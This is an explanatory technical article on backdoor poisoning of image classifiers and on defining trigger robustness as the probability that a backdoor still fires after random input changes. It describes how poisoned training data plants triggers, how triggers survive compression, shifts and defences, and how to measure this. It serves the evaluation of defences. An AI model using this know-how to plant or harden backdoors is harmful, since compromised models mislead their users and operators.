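# Measuring how reliably a backdoor trigger works after random changes to the input

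## Backdoors, triggers and the attack success rate

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, mostly in image-recognition systems. They usually express a backdoor's strength as its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it works, and they tend to measure that rate on perfect digital copies of the trigger. Outside the laboratory, a trigger often reaches the model shifted, blurred, rescaled or compressed, which is why it makes sense to measure instead the probability that the backdoor still works after a random change to the input.

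### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "deer". A neural network classifier uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. To train it, a developer supplies thousands of correctly labeled images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The weights come to encode whatever patterns in the training images predict the labels, so an attacker who can edit some of the training data can add a pattern of their own.

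Suppose the attacker wants a small square in the bottom right-hand corner of an image to produce the answer "deer". (The example in NIST's *backdoor pattern* entry, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also a square, of white pixels.) Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the basic recipe, which NIST (2025) lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker picks some training images at random, pastes the square onto copies of them, changes the label of every copy to "deer", and adds the copies to the training set. This is poisoning. The victim then trains on the whole set in the usual way. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the resulting loss as a sum of two parts, one for the *n* clean images and one for the *m* poisoned ones:

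$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(A(x_j)),\, t\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *y* the correct label of image *x*, *A(x)* the image with the square added, *t* the label "deer", and ℓ the loss on a single image. The poisoned images show cats, trucks and birds, and the square is the one thing they share. Weights that detect the square and raise the score for "deer" therefore lower every term in the second sum. They barely affect the first sum, because the clean images have no square.

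Gu and colleagues looked for this detector inside their own networks. In a handwritten-digit classifier, some first-layer filters (small templates that the network slides across the image) appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. A traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The same separation explains why a backdoored model looks normal. A careful user will test a new model on images not used in training, but those images do not carry the square, so the detector stays inactive. Gu and colleagues tried the digit attack on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In the traffic-sign network, the trigger was a yellow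 square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the foot of the sign. That network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for the honestly trained version, and classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images of speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs went up. A user might notice the drop by comparing the model with an honestly trained version, but a user who outsourced the training has no such version.

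*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys alternatives to the square trigger, including patterns blended faintly into the whole image, slight warps of its geometry, and everyday objects such as glasses. Some attacks leave every training label correct, while others edit the weights of a finished model instead of the training data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack called FLIP, which changes training labels but not images. It picks the false labels so that training on them follows the same course as training on conventionally poisoned data. With 3% of the labels changed in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the resulting network classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, though its accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points.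 These differences matter less for measuring a backdoor than for finding one, because the measurement needs only a label to look for in the output and a procedure that adds the trigger to an image.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

The procedure *A* turns an input *x* into the triggered input *A(x)*. With a 3-by-3 square and the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, *A* overwrites nine pixels and leaves the other 1,015 alone. The target label, *t*, is the output the attacker wants for *A(x)*. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly:

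$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target label. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write it as a conditional probability, which in the present notation is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(A(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

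To compute the attack success rate, a tester discards every test image whose true label is *t*, adds the trigger to the rest, and calculates the fraction that the model labels *t*.

Testers should exclude target-class images from the ASR because a correct label on one of them doesn't show whether the trigger had any effect. A picture of a deer with a square in the corner should be labelled "deer" anyway. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and a defended model still labels 90 of the 9,000 triggered non-deer images "deer". Its ASR is 1%. If the tester includes the deer and the model recognises 950 of them, the figure becomes 1,040 out of 10,000, or 10.4%, and a defence that nearly eliminated the backdoor appears to have left a tenth of it. The error matters most when a defence is working and is negligible when the ASR is high, since an ASR of 99% can rise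 by at most one point.

Wenger and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten people, and their backdoor-free models had an attack success rate of 10%. This is probably because the count included photographs of the target person. Their definition covers "any poisoned test images", which doesn't exclude those photographs, and an accurate ten-class model would score about 10% with them included.

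Papers compute the attack success rate over different sets of inputs, so rates from two papers may have different denominators. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) excludes target-class inputs, but the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues does not. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) is stricter and counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This removes errors unrelated to the backdoor, but it also means that two models with different errors are scored on different inputs. Dey and Islam count only images of a single source class, because their attacker only wants trucks to be classified as deer.

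The right baseline for the ASR can also be above zero. Dey and Islam trained a network on entirely clean labels and tested it on triggered images. It classified 0.1% of trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of dogs as "cat", because dogs and cats are easy to confuse. An ASR of 6% is therefore no evidence of a backdoor for dogs and cats, but would be fairly strong evidence of one for trucks and deer.

ASR also means little without clean accuracy, since a defence can reduce ASR to zero by making the model useless. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences reported ASR and about 48% reported clean accuracy. For security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. *SoK* also tested a selection of defences. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, all but one either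 left ASR high or pushed clean accuracy towards zero.

### What happens to a trigger on its way to the model

The usual ASR test measures the trigger under ideal conditions. A program writes the same nine pixel values into the same corner as during training and passes the result straight to the model. An attacker can do this only with access to the victim's image-processing pipeline while it is running, which Wenger and colleagues regard as a rather strong assumption. Without that access, the attacker has to place the trigger in a physical scene or a file, which other people's equipment then converts into the model's input.

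An attacker who sticks a printed square on a road sign does not control the distance or angle from which a passing car photographs it, so the square's position, size and tilt vary between photographs. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, conclude that this makes attacks with a fixed trigger far less effective in physical settings. Their earlier experiments had shown that a shift of two or three pixels could more than halve the attack success rate. Wenger and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven physical objects such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. In one network, six of the objects reached a success rate of 98% or more, while the seventh, earrings, reached only 69%. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs left the success rate high, especially for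 the larger objects, even at levels that visibly lowered the model's accuracy.

The two results are probably compatible, because the trigger varied across Wenger's training images, while the digital square in the earlier experiments always had the same pixels in the same place. Wenger's volunteers posed indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, and the training procedure also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. Some attackers now add such variety deliberately. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on systems that locate objects in a scene, uses a mug as its trigger and trains on views of it from several angles and distances.

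JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by storing fine detail coarsely, which can disable the many inconspicuous triggers that consist almost entirely of such detail. In *Checkerboard* (2026), JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the ASR of a trigger with pixel-level detail below 1% on CIFAR-10, though a coarser version of the pattern still worked at the milder settings. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, warn that tests on uncompressed images make attacks look more effective than they are. They focus mainly on poisoned training images, where compression can stop the backdoor from forming at all. In *Checkerboard*, the backdoor does form, but the compressed test image no longer activates it.

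Resizing is easy to forget because it is so routine. If a program shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 before classifying it, a square nine pixels wide becomes about two pixels wide, with its edges averaged into the background.

A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what the trigger looks like can deliberately alter every incoming image in the hope of disabling it. In their 2020 experiments, Li and colleagues mirrored each test image left to right, which moves a square trigger from the right-hand corner to the left-hand one. In one network, ASR fell from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. The same flip had almost no effect on a different attack, whose ASR was 95.6% before and 95.7% after. Similarly, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that JPEG compression,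 reduced colour depth and random geometric changes weakened pasted-on triggers of the *BadNets* type but hardly affected a trigger made from a prominent natural feature of the images. The triggers in *Lilith* (2026) kept working through flips, noise, compression, resizing, partial covering and changes of brightness.

Two backdoors can both score close to 100% on exact copies of their triggers, yet one may fail after a single JPEG conversion while the other still works after all the processing a phone and a website apply to a picture. Published evaluations do little to distinguish them. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers test against simple, visible patches, that over 73% of defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that only about 58% consider an attacker who knows of the defence.

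Measuring the attack success rate on altered inputs helps with both evaluating defences and assessing threats. An engineer deciding, for example, whether to shift every incoming image by a random amount before classifying it can apply the same kind of shift to triggered images, measure how often the backdoor still fires, and compare the reduction with the loss of clean accuracy. Someone with a suspect model and a known or reconstructed trigger can imitate the camera, file format and resizing of the real system to decide how urgently to act. A high success rate under those conditions would be a reason to withdraw the model.

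## Defining robustness as a probability of activation

A success rate measured after a left-right flip describes only that alteration. Cameras and randomised defences produce a different alteration each time, so a general measure of robustness has to average over both alterations and inputs. In an appendix to *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define robustness, *R*, as the probability that a model still returns the attacker's label when both the input and the alteration are random. They wrote the formula for an unusual attack on an unusual kind of image classifier, but it applies to any backdoor. The ordinary attack success rate and two earlier measures of robustness are special cases of it.

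### Concept bottleneck models and the CAT attack

Most image classifiers compute label scores from pixels through layers of numbers that mean nothing to a person. A concept bottleneck model uses two networks. The first, *g*, converts the image into a list of concepts, which are attributes a person can recognise, such as "short beak" or "white wings". The second, *f*, predicts the label from this list alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, describes their aim as reasoning that people can inspect. For example, when a model mislabels a bird, an ornithologist can check the list to see which attributes *g* misjudged.

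Lai and colleagues ran many of their experiments on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and described each photograph with 116 binary concepts, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Their attack, CAT, places the trigger in the concept list instead of the pixels. In the main CUB experiments, the attacker chooses 20 concepts that have little bearing on the target species and poisons a small share of the training examples by setting all 20 to the same value. That value is 1 if most concepts in the dataset are usually absent, and 0 if most are usually present. Here *A* overwrites 20 of the 116 entries, much as the *BadNets* square overwrites nine pixels in an image.

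When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training examples, CAT had an attack success rate of 59.3%. A refined version, CAT+, reached 93.0% by picking the concepts one at a time for their correlation with the target label. Clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to about 75% with both.

### Splitting the probability into two averages

In the present notation, the definition is

$$R = \Pr_{x,\,S}\big[f(S(A(x))) = t\big]$$

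where *x* is a random input and *S* a random alteration. (For Lai and colleagues, the input is a concept list, which they write as **c**.) *S* is a randomly chosen function. If the alteration is a rotation, one draw might turn the image by four degrees and the next by eleven. The nested brackets give the order of events: the attacker adds the trigger, a camera or a defender alters the result, and the model classifies what arrives.

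The probability of an event equals the average of its indicator, a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. *R* is therefore an integral of the indicator over the joint distribution of inputs and alterations:

$$R = \iint \mathbf{1}\{f(S(A(x))) = t\}\; dP(x, S)$$

Lai and colleagues assume that the input and the alteration are independent, so knowing which image has arrived reveals nothing about which alteration it will receive. The joint distribution is then the product of the two separate distributions, and one integral fits inside the other:

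$$R = \int \left( \int \mathbf{1}\{f(S(A(x))) = t\}\; dP(S) \right) dP(x)$$

Inside the large brackets, *x* stays fixed while *S* varies. The inner integral is the probability that the trigger works on that one input, which is the per-input activation probability:

$$R_x = \Pr_S\big[f(S(A(x))) = t\big]$$

The outer integral averages this quantity over the inputs, which gives

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x[R_x]$$

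To compute the average activation probability, a tester randomly alters one triggered image many times and records the share of altered copies that the model labels *t*. The tester then repeats this for other triggered images and averages the shares.

The tester can also compute *R* by averaging in the opposite order. This means applying one fixed alteration *s* to every triggered input, calling the resulting success rate ASR*ₛ*, and averaging ASR*ₛ* over the distribution of alterations. The tester can use *R_x* to identify the inputs on which the trigger works reliably and ASR*ₛ* to identify the alterations that disable it.

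### An example with four concepts

Suppose a trigger sets four binary concepts to 1, and the alteration independently flips each one back to 0 with probability 0.1. On half of the inputs, the model returns the target label if at least three concepts are still 1, and on the other half only if all four are. Without the alteration, all four concepts are 1, so the attack success rate is 100%.

All four concepts survive with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, which is the value of *R_x* for the stricter inputs. Exactly three survive with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916, so the more tolerant inputs have *R_x* = 0.6561 + 0.2916 = 0.9477. The average of the two is

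$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9477) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6561) = 0.8019$$

A backdoor that never fails in the usual test therefore fails on about one altered input in five. The other order of integration starts from the alterations and arrives at the same figure:

| Concepts that flip back | Probability | Success rate over all inputs | Contribution to *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6561 | 100% | 0.6561 |
| One | 0.2916 | 50% | 0.1458 |
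| Two or more | 0.0523 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.8019** |

*R* depends on more than the flip rate of 0.1. If the four concepts always flipped together, still with probability 0.1, every input would have *R_x* = 0.9 and *R* would rise to 0.90. *R_x* would fall slightly for the tolerant inputs and rise a lot for the strict ones. A tester therefore has to specify the whole distribution of *S*, including how its parts vary together.

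### Earlier measures as special cases

The attack success rate is the average of *R_x* when *S* leaves every input unchanged. Each *R_x* is then 1 if the model returns the target label on the triggered input and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the fraction of inputs on which the trigger works.

Li and colleagues had defined a less general measure in 2020, which they call transformation robustness. (In their notation *S* adds the trigger and *T* alters the image. *S* remains the alteration here.) It is the attack success rate after a transformation *T* with a given parameter θ, such as the number of pixels by which to shrink the image:

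$$R_T = \Pr\big[f(T(A(x);\theta)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

This corresponds to ASR*ₛ*, the success rate under one fixed transformation, so it equals *R* when the distribution puts all its probability on that transformation. The 1.1% success rate they measured after mirroring each image is a transformation robustness in this sense.

One of their defences, ShrinkPad, goes beyond the definition because it places the image at random. It shrinks the image by a few pixels, then adds a black border around it to restore the original size, with the position in the frame chosen at random. A single success rate under ShrinkPad averages over placements as well as images, and so estimates *R*. In the same network as the mirroring test, the *BadNets* attack had a success rate of 22.7% after shrinking by two pixels and 1.6% after shrinking by four. A 30-by-30 image fits into a 32-by-32 frame in nine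 positions. The 22.7% is close to the rate expected if the trigger always worked in two of those positions and never in the other seven, but also to the rate expected if it worked on about a fifth of the images in every position. Reporting ASR*ₛ* for each position would distinguish the two.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, define a quantity for a single input, called samplewise trigger robustness. The alteration is Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to every pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

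$$R_x = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(A(x) + \varepsilon) = t\big]$$

This is the per-input activation probability for one family of alterations, and its average over inputs is *R* under Gaussian noise. When σ is very small, the noise almost never changes the label, so the measure approaches 1 on inputs where the trigger works and 0 on the rest, unless an input lies exactly on the boundary between two labels. Averaging those limits recovers the attack success rate. (Xiang and colleagues use the smallest value over a few inputs instead of the mean, because they need it for a theorem about detecting backdoors.)

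| Measure | Alteration | Inputs counted | Averages over inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | None | Outside the target class | Yes |
| Transformation robustness (Li and colleagues) | One given transformation | Outside the target class | Yes |
| Samplewise trigger robustness (Xiang and colleagues) | Gaussian noise | One input of any class | No |
| *R* (Lai and colleagues) | Any distribution | Any class | Yes |

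The "inputs counted" column shows a complication, which is that the formula for *R* in Lai and colleagues does not exclude the target class. Their own success rates do exclude it, so even without any alteration, their *R* is not quite the same as their attack success rate. If the target class makes up a share π of the inputs, the two versions are related by

$$R_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{non-target}} + \pi\,R_{\text{target}}$$

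and can differ by at most π. With 200 bird species of about equal size, the difference is no more than half a percentage point. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it can reach ten points. The simplest remedy is to leave the target class out of the distribution of *x* from the start. *R* and the attack success rate then cover the same inputs, and any difference between them comes from the alteration.

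Researchers use the same two-level average for models without backdoors. Zhao's guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines a model's robustness at one input as the probability that a random perturbation leaves its prediction unchanged. The mean over all inputs is "total statistical robustness". The main difference is that Zhao compares the new prediction with the old one, whereas *R* compares it with the target label. The two measures agree on any input where the unaltered trigger works. Where it fails, an alteration can occasionally make it work, so *R* can exceed the attack success rate. For example, a backdoor that Li and colleagues trained on randomly transformed images succeeded on 86.0% of unaltered triggered images and on 97.2% after a two-pixel ShrinkPad.

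*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) contains a similar measurement, the average success rate over many backdoored inputs after adding a perturbation drawn from a uniform distribution. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, uses "trigger robustness" differently, to mean tolerance of small changes to the trigger. In that sense, a more robust trigger is one that more inputs can activate, so robustness describes the size of the region of inputs that set off the backdoor. *R* instead measures how often a particular random process keeps a triggered input inside that region, and can be calculated only after specifying the process.

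### When the alteration depends on the input

Independence is often a poor assumption outside the laboratory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that camera noise can be stronger in the darker parts of an image and that motion blur can depend on the speed of the object. They therefore let the distribution of perturbations vary with the input. The same change to the definition of *R* gives

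$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Pr_{S \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(S(A(x))) = t\big]\Big]$$

*R* is still the mean of the per-input probabilities, because that step follows from the rules of conditional probability and does not require independence. Independence lets the tester use one distribution of alterations for every input. Without it, the tester must draw each image's alterations from the distribution that applies to that image.

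The original formula still holds for some random changes that appear to depend on the image. For example, a program can apply the same rule, "add more noise where the pixels are darker", to every image. The rule affects each image differently, but the random numbers behind it are independent of the image. The program must apply the rule to the triggered image, since a dark trigger will receive more noise than the lighter background it covers. Motion blur is harder to handle because a sharp test photograph of a car doesn't show how fast the car was going. The tester needs separate information about which objects tend to be blurred.

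The four-concept example shows how much this can matter. Suppose conditions are good half of the time, when no concept flips, and bad the other half, when each of the four flips with probability 0.2. If the conditions have nothing to do with the input, *R* is 0.81. If bad conditions always coincide with the strict inputs, which need all four concepts, it is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^4) = 0.70$$

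If they always coincide with the tolerant inputs instead, *R* is 0.91. The overall mix of alterations is the same in all three cases, so a tester who collected those alterations in the field and assigned them to test images at random would report 0.81 every time.

### What Lai and colleagues measured

Lai and colleagues mislabel the double integral as a "stochastic differential equation", but their derivation is correct. The expression is an ordinary integral of an indicator, and nothing in *R* changes over time. A stochastic differential equation describes a quantity that changes over time under continual random shocks, such as a share price.

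A more serious problem is that the paper never specifies the perturbation distribution. It describes *S* only as coming from a "perturbation space", so nobody can calculate *R* for the attack from the definition given. The paper also reports no value for *R*. Its tables of attack results list clean accuracy and attack success rate for different datasets, target classes, trigger sizes and amounts of poisoning. It derives a Bayesian interval for the probability that a trigger activates, but the formula uses only the numbers of successes and trials, not *S*. One test involves a defence that divides the training data into groups with similar concept lists, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. This reduced the success rate of CAT+ from 89.7% to between 16.6% and 42.8%, depending on the number of groups. Since the defence replaces the model and leaves the input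 unchanged, the result is an ordinary attack success rate for a different model.

Attack success rates vary greatly with the target. Lai and colleagues tried 50 bird species as targets, with the same number of trigger concepts and the same amount of poisoning, and the success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.1%. Even a carefully measured *R* for one target species would therefore be weak evidence about another.

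Their test procedure also limits what *R* could measure for this attack. They pass each test image through the first network, store the list of concepts it produces, write the trigger directly into that list and give it to the second network. As they acknowledge, a real attacker could not do this, because users supply images and the model computes the concepts itself. The *S* in their formula acts on the concept list after the trigger is added. *R* therefore measures how well the second network tolerates errors in the concepts, not the effect of blurring or compressing a photograph.

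To define *R* for altered photographs, one needs a way of putting the trigger into the image. Let *F* be a program that changes a photograph so that the first network reports the trigger concepts. The alteration then comes between *F* and the first network:

$$R_{\text{image}} = \Pr_{x,\,S}\big[f(g(S(F(x)))) = t\big]$$

This can be far lower than the concept-level *R*. If a slight blur stops *g* from detecting any of the trigger concepts, the attack fails no matter how tolerant *f* is. Blur may also change concepts outside the trigger, and it is likely to change several at once, so independent flips with a single rate would model it poorly.

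Lai and colleagues built a preliminary version of *F*, a neural network that takes a bird photograph and returns a modified one. About 72% of the modified photographs produced a concept list containing the trigger, and the attack success rate was 53.3%, compared with 59.3% when they wrote the trigger into the list directly. In the journal version, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the 53.3% as evidence that the attack is practical from end to end. It shows that an attacker can change the concepts by modifying the image. But the experiment included no random blurring, shifting or compression of the modified photographs, so it corresponds to *R* only when *S* does nothing.

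Other work on concept bottleneck models suggests that robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to another. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that concept bottlenecks made models more robust to geometric adversarial perturbations but more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. Those experiments tested deliberate attempts to cause mistakes, not backdoors, but a trigger that survives one kind of change may likewise fail under another.

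### Average and worst-case robustness

Much of the research on robustness ignores probability and considers the worst case. A model is robust at an input, in this stricter sense, if no change within a fixed distance γ alters its answer. The distance might be the largest change to any single pixel value, or the Euclidean length of the change as a whole. For a triggered input, worst-case robustness is

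$$W_x = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(A(x)+\varepsilon) = t \text{ for every } \varepsilon \text{ with } \lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single failure within the distance makes *W_x* zero, however rare it is. If the random alterations also stay within the distance, *W_x* can never exceed *R_x*. When *W_x* is 1, every allowed alteration works, so *R_x* is also 1, and when *W_x* is 0, *R_x* can't be lower. Ordinary Gaussian noise occasionally produces changes beyond the distance, so it meets this condition only if the tester discards those draws.

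A model can be much less robust to worst-case changes than to random ones. Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without a trigger, counting only images that it had originally classified correctly. When they allowed each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to change by up to 4, uniform random noise left the label unchanged 99.7% of the time. They then used a ten-step search that follows the model's gradients towards a mistake, and only 34.9% of the images kept their label. With changes of up to 16, the figures were 97.3% for random noise and 0.05% for the search. A search can miss a harmful change, so the true worst-case figures may be lower.

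A simplified calculation shows how this happens. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. Imagine that the target label leads its nearest rival by some margin, and that raising any of the 3,072 numbers by one unit moves the margin by one unit, up for some numbers and down for others. If the noise changes each number by a uniform random amount between −γ and γ, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the margin is

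$$\gamma\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\gamma$$

A margin of 160γ is five standard deviations, so random noise would eliminate it only about once in 3.5 million draws, and *R_x* is almost exactly 1. But *W_x* is 0, because someone who knew which way to move each number to reduce the margin could eliminate it by moving them all by a little over 5% of γ (3,072 × 0.052γ ≈ 160γ).

Removing the trigger always stops a backdoor from activating. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses this to argue that a small trigger cannot be robust in the worst case. Let δ = *A(x)* − *x* be the change that the trigger makes. Subtracting δ from the triggered image restores the original, which the backdoored model classifies correctly. If δ is no larger than γ, this subtraction is one of the allowed changes, so *W_x* is 0 for every non-target image that the model normally gets right. Random noise has a negligible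 chance of equalling −δ. A trigger can therefore keep working after almost every random change of a given size and still fail after one no larger than the trigger.

Worst-case robustness is therefore little use for comparing small triggers, because nearly all of them score zero. It also assumes an opponent who can choose the most damaging change. In most robustness research, that opponent is an attacker trying to make the model go wrong. In a test of trigger robustness, the changes usually come from a camera, whose distortions aren't chosen to defeat the trigger, or from a defender, who can't choose the most damaging change without knowing what the trigger looks like. Zhao recommends the probabilistic measure when it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. A defender who randomises inputs is in a similar position, except that the failure is a successful activation.

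*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an intermediate standard, in which models are trained to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Similarly, a triggered input could count as robust if, say, *R_x* is at least 0.99. It would then qualify even if rare alterations force *W_x* to zero, but not if the trigger works only four times out of five.

The average is the wrong measure if the defender knows the trigger and can choose the alteration to counter it. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. If the reconstruction is accurate, the defender can find and undo the trigger in each image, so a high *R* under random noise is no evidence that the backdoor would survive.

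## Choosing the random perturbations

*R* depends on the perturbation distribution, which is the probability distribution that supplies each random alteration *S*. The same backdoor can therefore score near 0 under one distribution and near 1 under another. To specify the distribution, a tester has to choose the purpose of the measurement, the family of alterations, the range and probabilities of their parameters, and the order in which to combine them. It helps to choose them in that sequence, because each choice narrows the next.

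### Natural variation or a particular defence

Most testers want to know how often a trigger would still work, either after the changes an input ordinarily undergoes between the scene or file and the model, or after a particular defence.

A defence's code already defines the distribution of random perturbations. The tester should run that code on triggered inputs with the settings the defender will use, including the probabilities. If the defence shifts images by up to four pixels, a test with shifts of up to eight pixels measures a different defence.

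For natural variation, the tester has to collect evidence, such as the compression settings of files users have uploaded, or photographs of a printed trigger from the distances and angles at which the system's cameras work. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers studying probabilistic robustness expect the assessor to justify the distribution for each application, and that this is often infeasible. Many papers use uniform or Gaussian noise instead.

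The choice of noise distribution can greatly affect the result. Wang and colleagues ran trigger-free tests on CIFAR-10 that allowed pixel changes of up to 16. A ResNet-18 network kept its original label 97.2% of the time under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise. When they trained a small network to find a more damaging noise distribution within the same limit, ResNet-18 kept its label 76.3% of the time.

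The distribution also affected which model looked more robust. ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 under uniform noise (97.2% to 94.9%), but lower under the learned distributions (76.3% to 86.8%). Part of the latter gap arose because the search for damaging noise used features computed by the network under test. When both searches used features from the same network, ResNet-50 still scored higher, but by only 0.4 to 4.1 points.

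A tester without good evidence about natural variation can calculate *R* under several plausible distributions and report the lowest and highest values. Which value is more cautious depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues look for the lowest because they are measuring correct predictions, but someone deciding whether to withdraw a suspect model should plan for the highest, since a high *R* means that the backdoor fires often. The set of distributions also needs limits, because Wang and colleagues prove that without them the lowest value equals worst-case robustness, which is zero for nearly every small trigger.

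### Families, ranges and probabilities

A family is a type of alteration with adjustable parameters, such as a shift by *a* pixels across and *b* pixels down. In 2020, Li and colleagues showed that different families can affect a backdoor very differently. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on a *BadNets* trigger, a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner, then changed either the trigger's location or its appearance in the test images.

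Moving the square by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. To test appearance, Li and colleagues left the square in place and changed its grey value from 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Darker values reduced the success rate sharply, while brighter ones had no effect. They left the explanation to future work, but the network may have learned to detect the contrast between the grey and black pixels, which dimming reduces and brightening increases.

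The sensitivity to location is probably due largely to the training procedure, which randomly shifted the images before adding the trigger, so the square always appeared in the same place. An attacker who also moves the trigger during training can expect a different result. Both experiments also changed only the trigger, which a camera or a preprocessing program can't do. The definition of *R* applies the alteration to the whole triggered input, so a test of shifts should move the picture and the square together.

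After choosing a family, the tester has to give the probability of each parameter value as well as the range. Suppose a trigger near the middle of an image always works after a shift of at most one pixel along each axis, and never after a larger one. If the horizontal and vertical shifts are independent and uniform over the whole numbers from −*k* to *k*, then

$$R = \left(\frac{3}{2k+1}\right)^2$$

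This gives 1 for *k* = 1, 0.36 for *k* = 2 and 0.11 for *k* = 4. Now suppose the shifts can still reach four pixels but follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one pixel, rounded to whole pixels. Each shift is then at most one pixel with probability 0.866, so *R* is 0.866² = 0.75. "Random shifts of up to four pixels" could therefore describe either test, even though the trigger works 11% of the time in one and 75% of the time in the other.

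The tester should also record details that seem minor, such as how the program fills the strip that a shift exposes at the edge of the image and how it calculates pixel values when resizing.

### The order of alterations

Li and colleagues define a compound transformation as a sequence in which each step acts on the output of the one before:

$$S(x) = T_n\big(\cdots T_2(T_1(x))\cdots\big)$$

The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a program shrinks a 64-by-64 image to 32 by 32 by averaging each block of four pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 reaches the model at full strength if it is added after the shrinking, but if it is added before, the averaging halves its standard deviation to 10. In one of the backdoored networks that Li and colleagues tested, noise with a standard deviation of 20 reduced clean accuracy to 36.4%, while 10 reduced it only to 79.8%.

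In other cases the order doesn't affect *R*. Shifting an image three pixels to the right and then mirroring it has the same effect, except at the edges, as mirroring it and then shifting it three pixels to the left. Swapping the steps therefore changes where the trigger lands in any single draw, but if left and right shifts are equally likely, both orders produce the same distribution of positions and the same *R*.

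It is safest to apply perturbations in the order they occur in the real system. For a photograph, blur comes first because it arises in the lens or through movement. Sensor noise, compression and resizing follow. A defence that randomises inputs usually acts after these. Testing it on undegraded digital images measures only the defence's effect, which may understate how often the trigger fails in use.

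### Plotting activation against severity

A single value of *R* describes one level of severity, and the choice of level is often arbitrary. A curve is more useful. Let θ be the severity, such as the standard deviation of the noise, and *S*_θ a random alteration at that severity. The tester measures the average activation probability and the clean accuracy at each level and plots both on the same axes:

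$$R(\theta) = \Pr\big[f(S_\theta(A(x))) = t\big], \qquad C(\theta) = \Pr\big[f(S_\theta(x)) = y\big]$$

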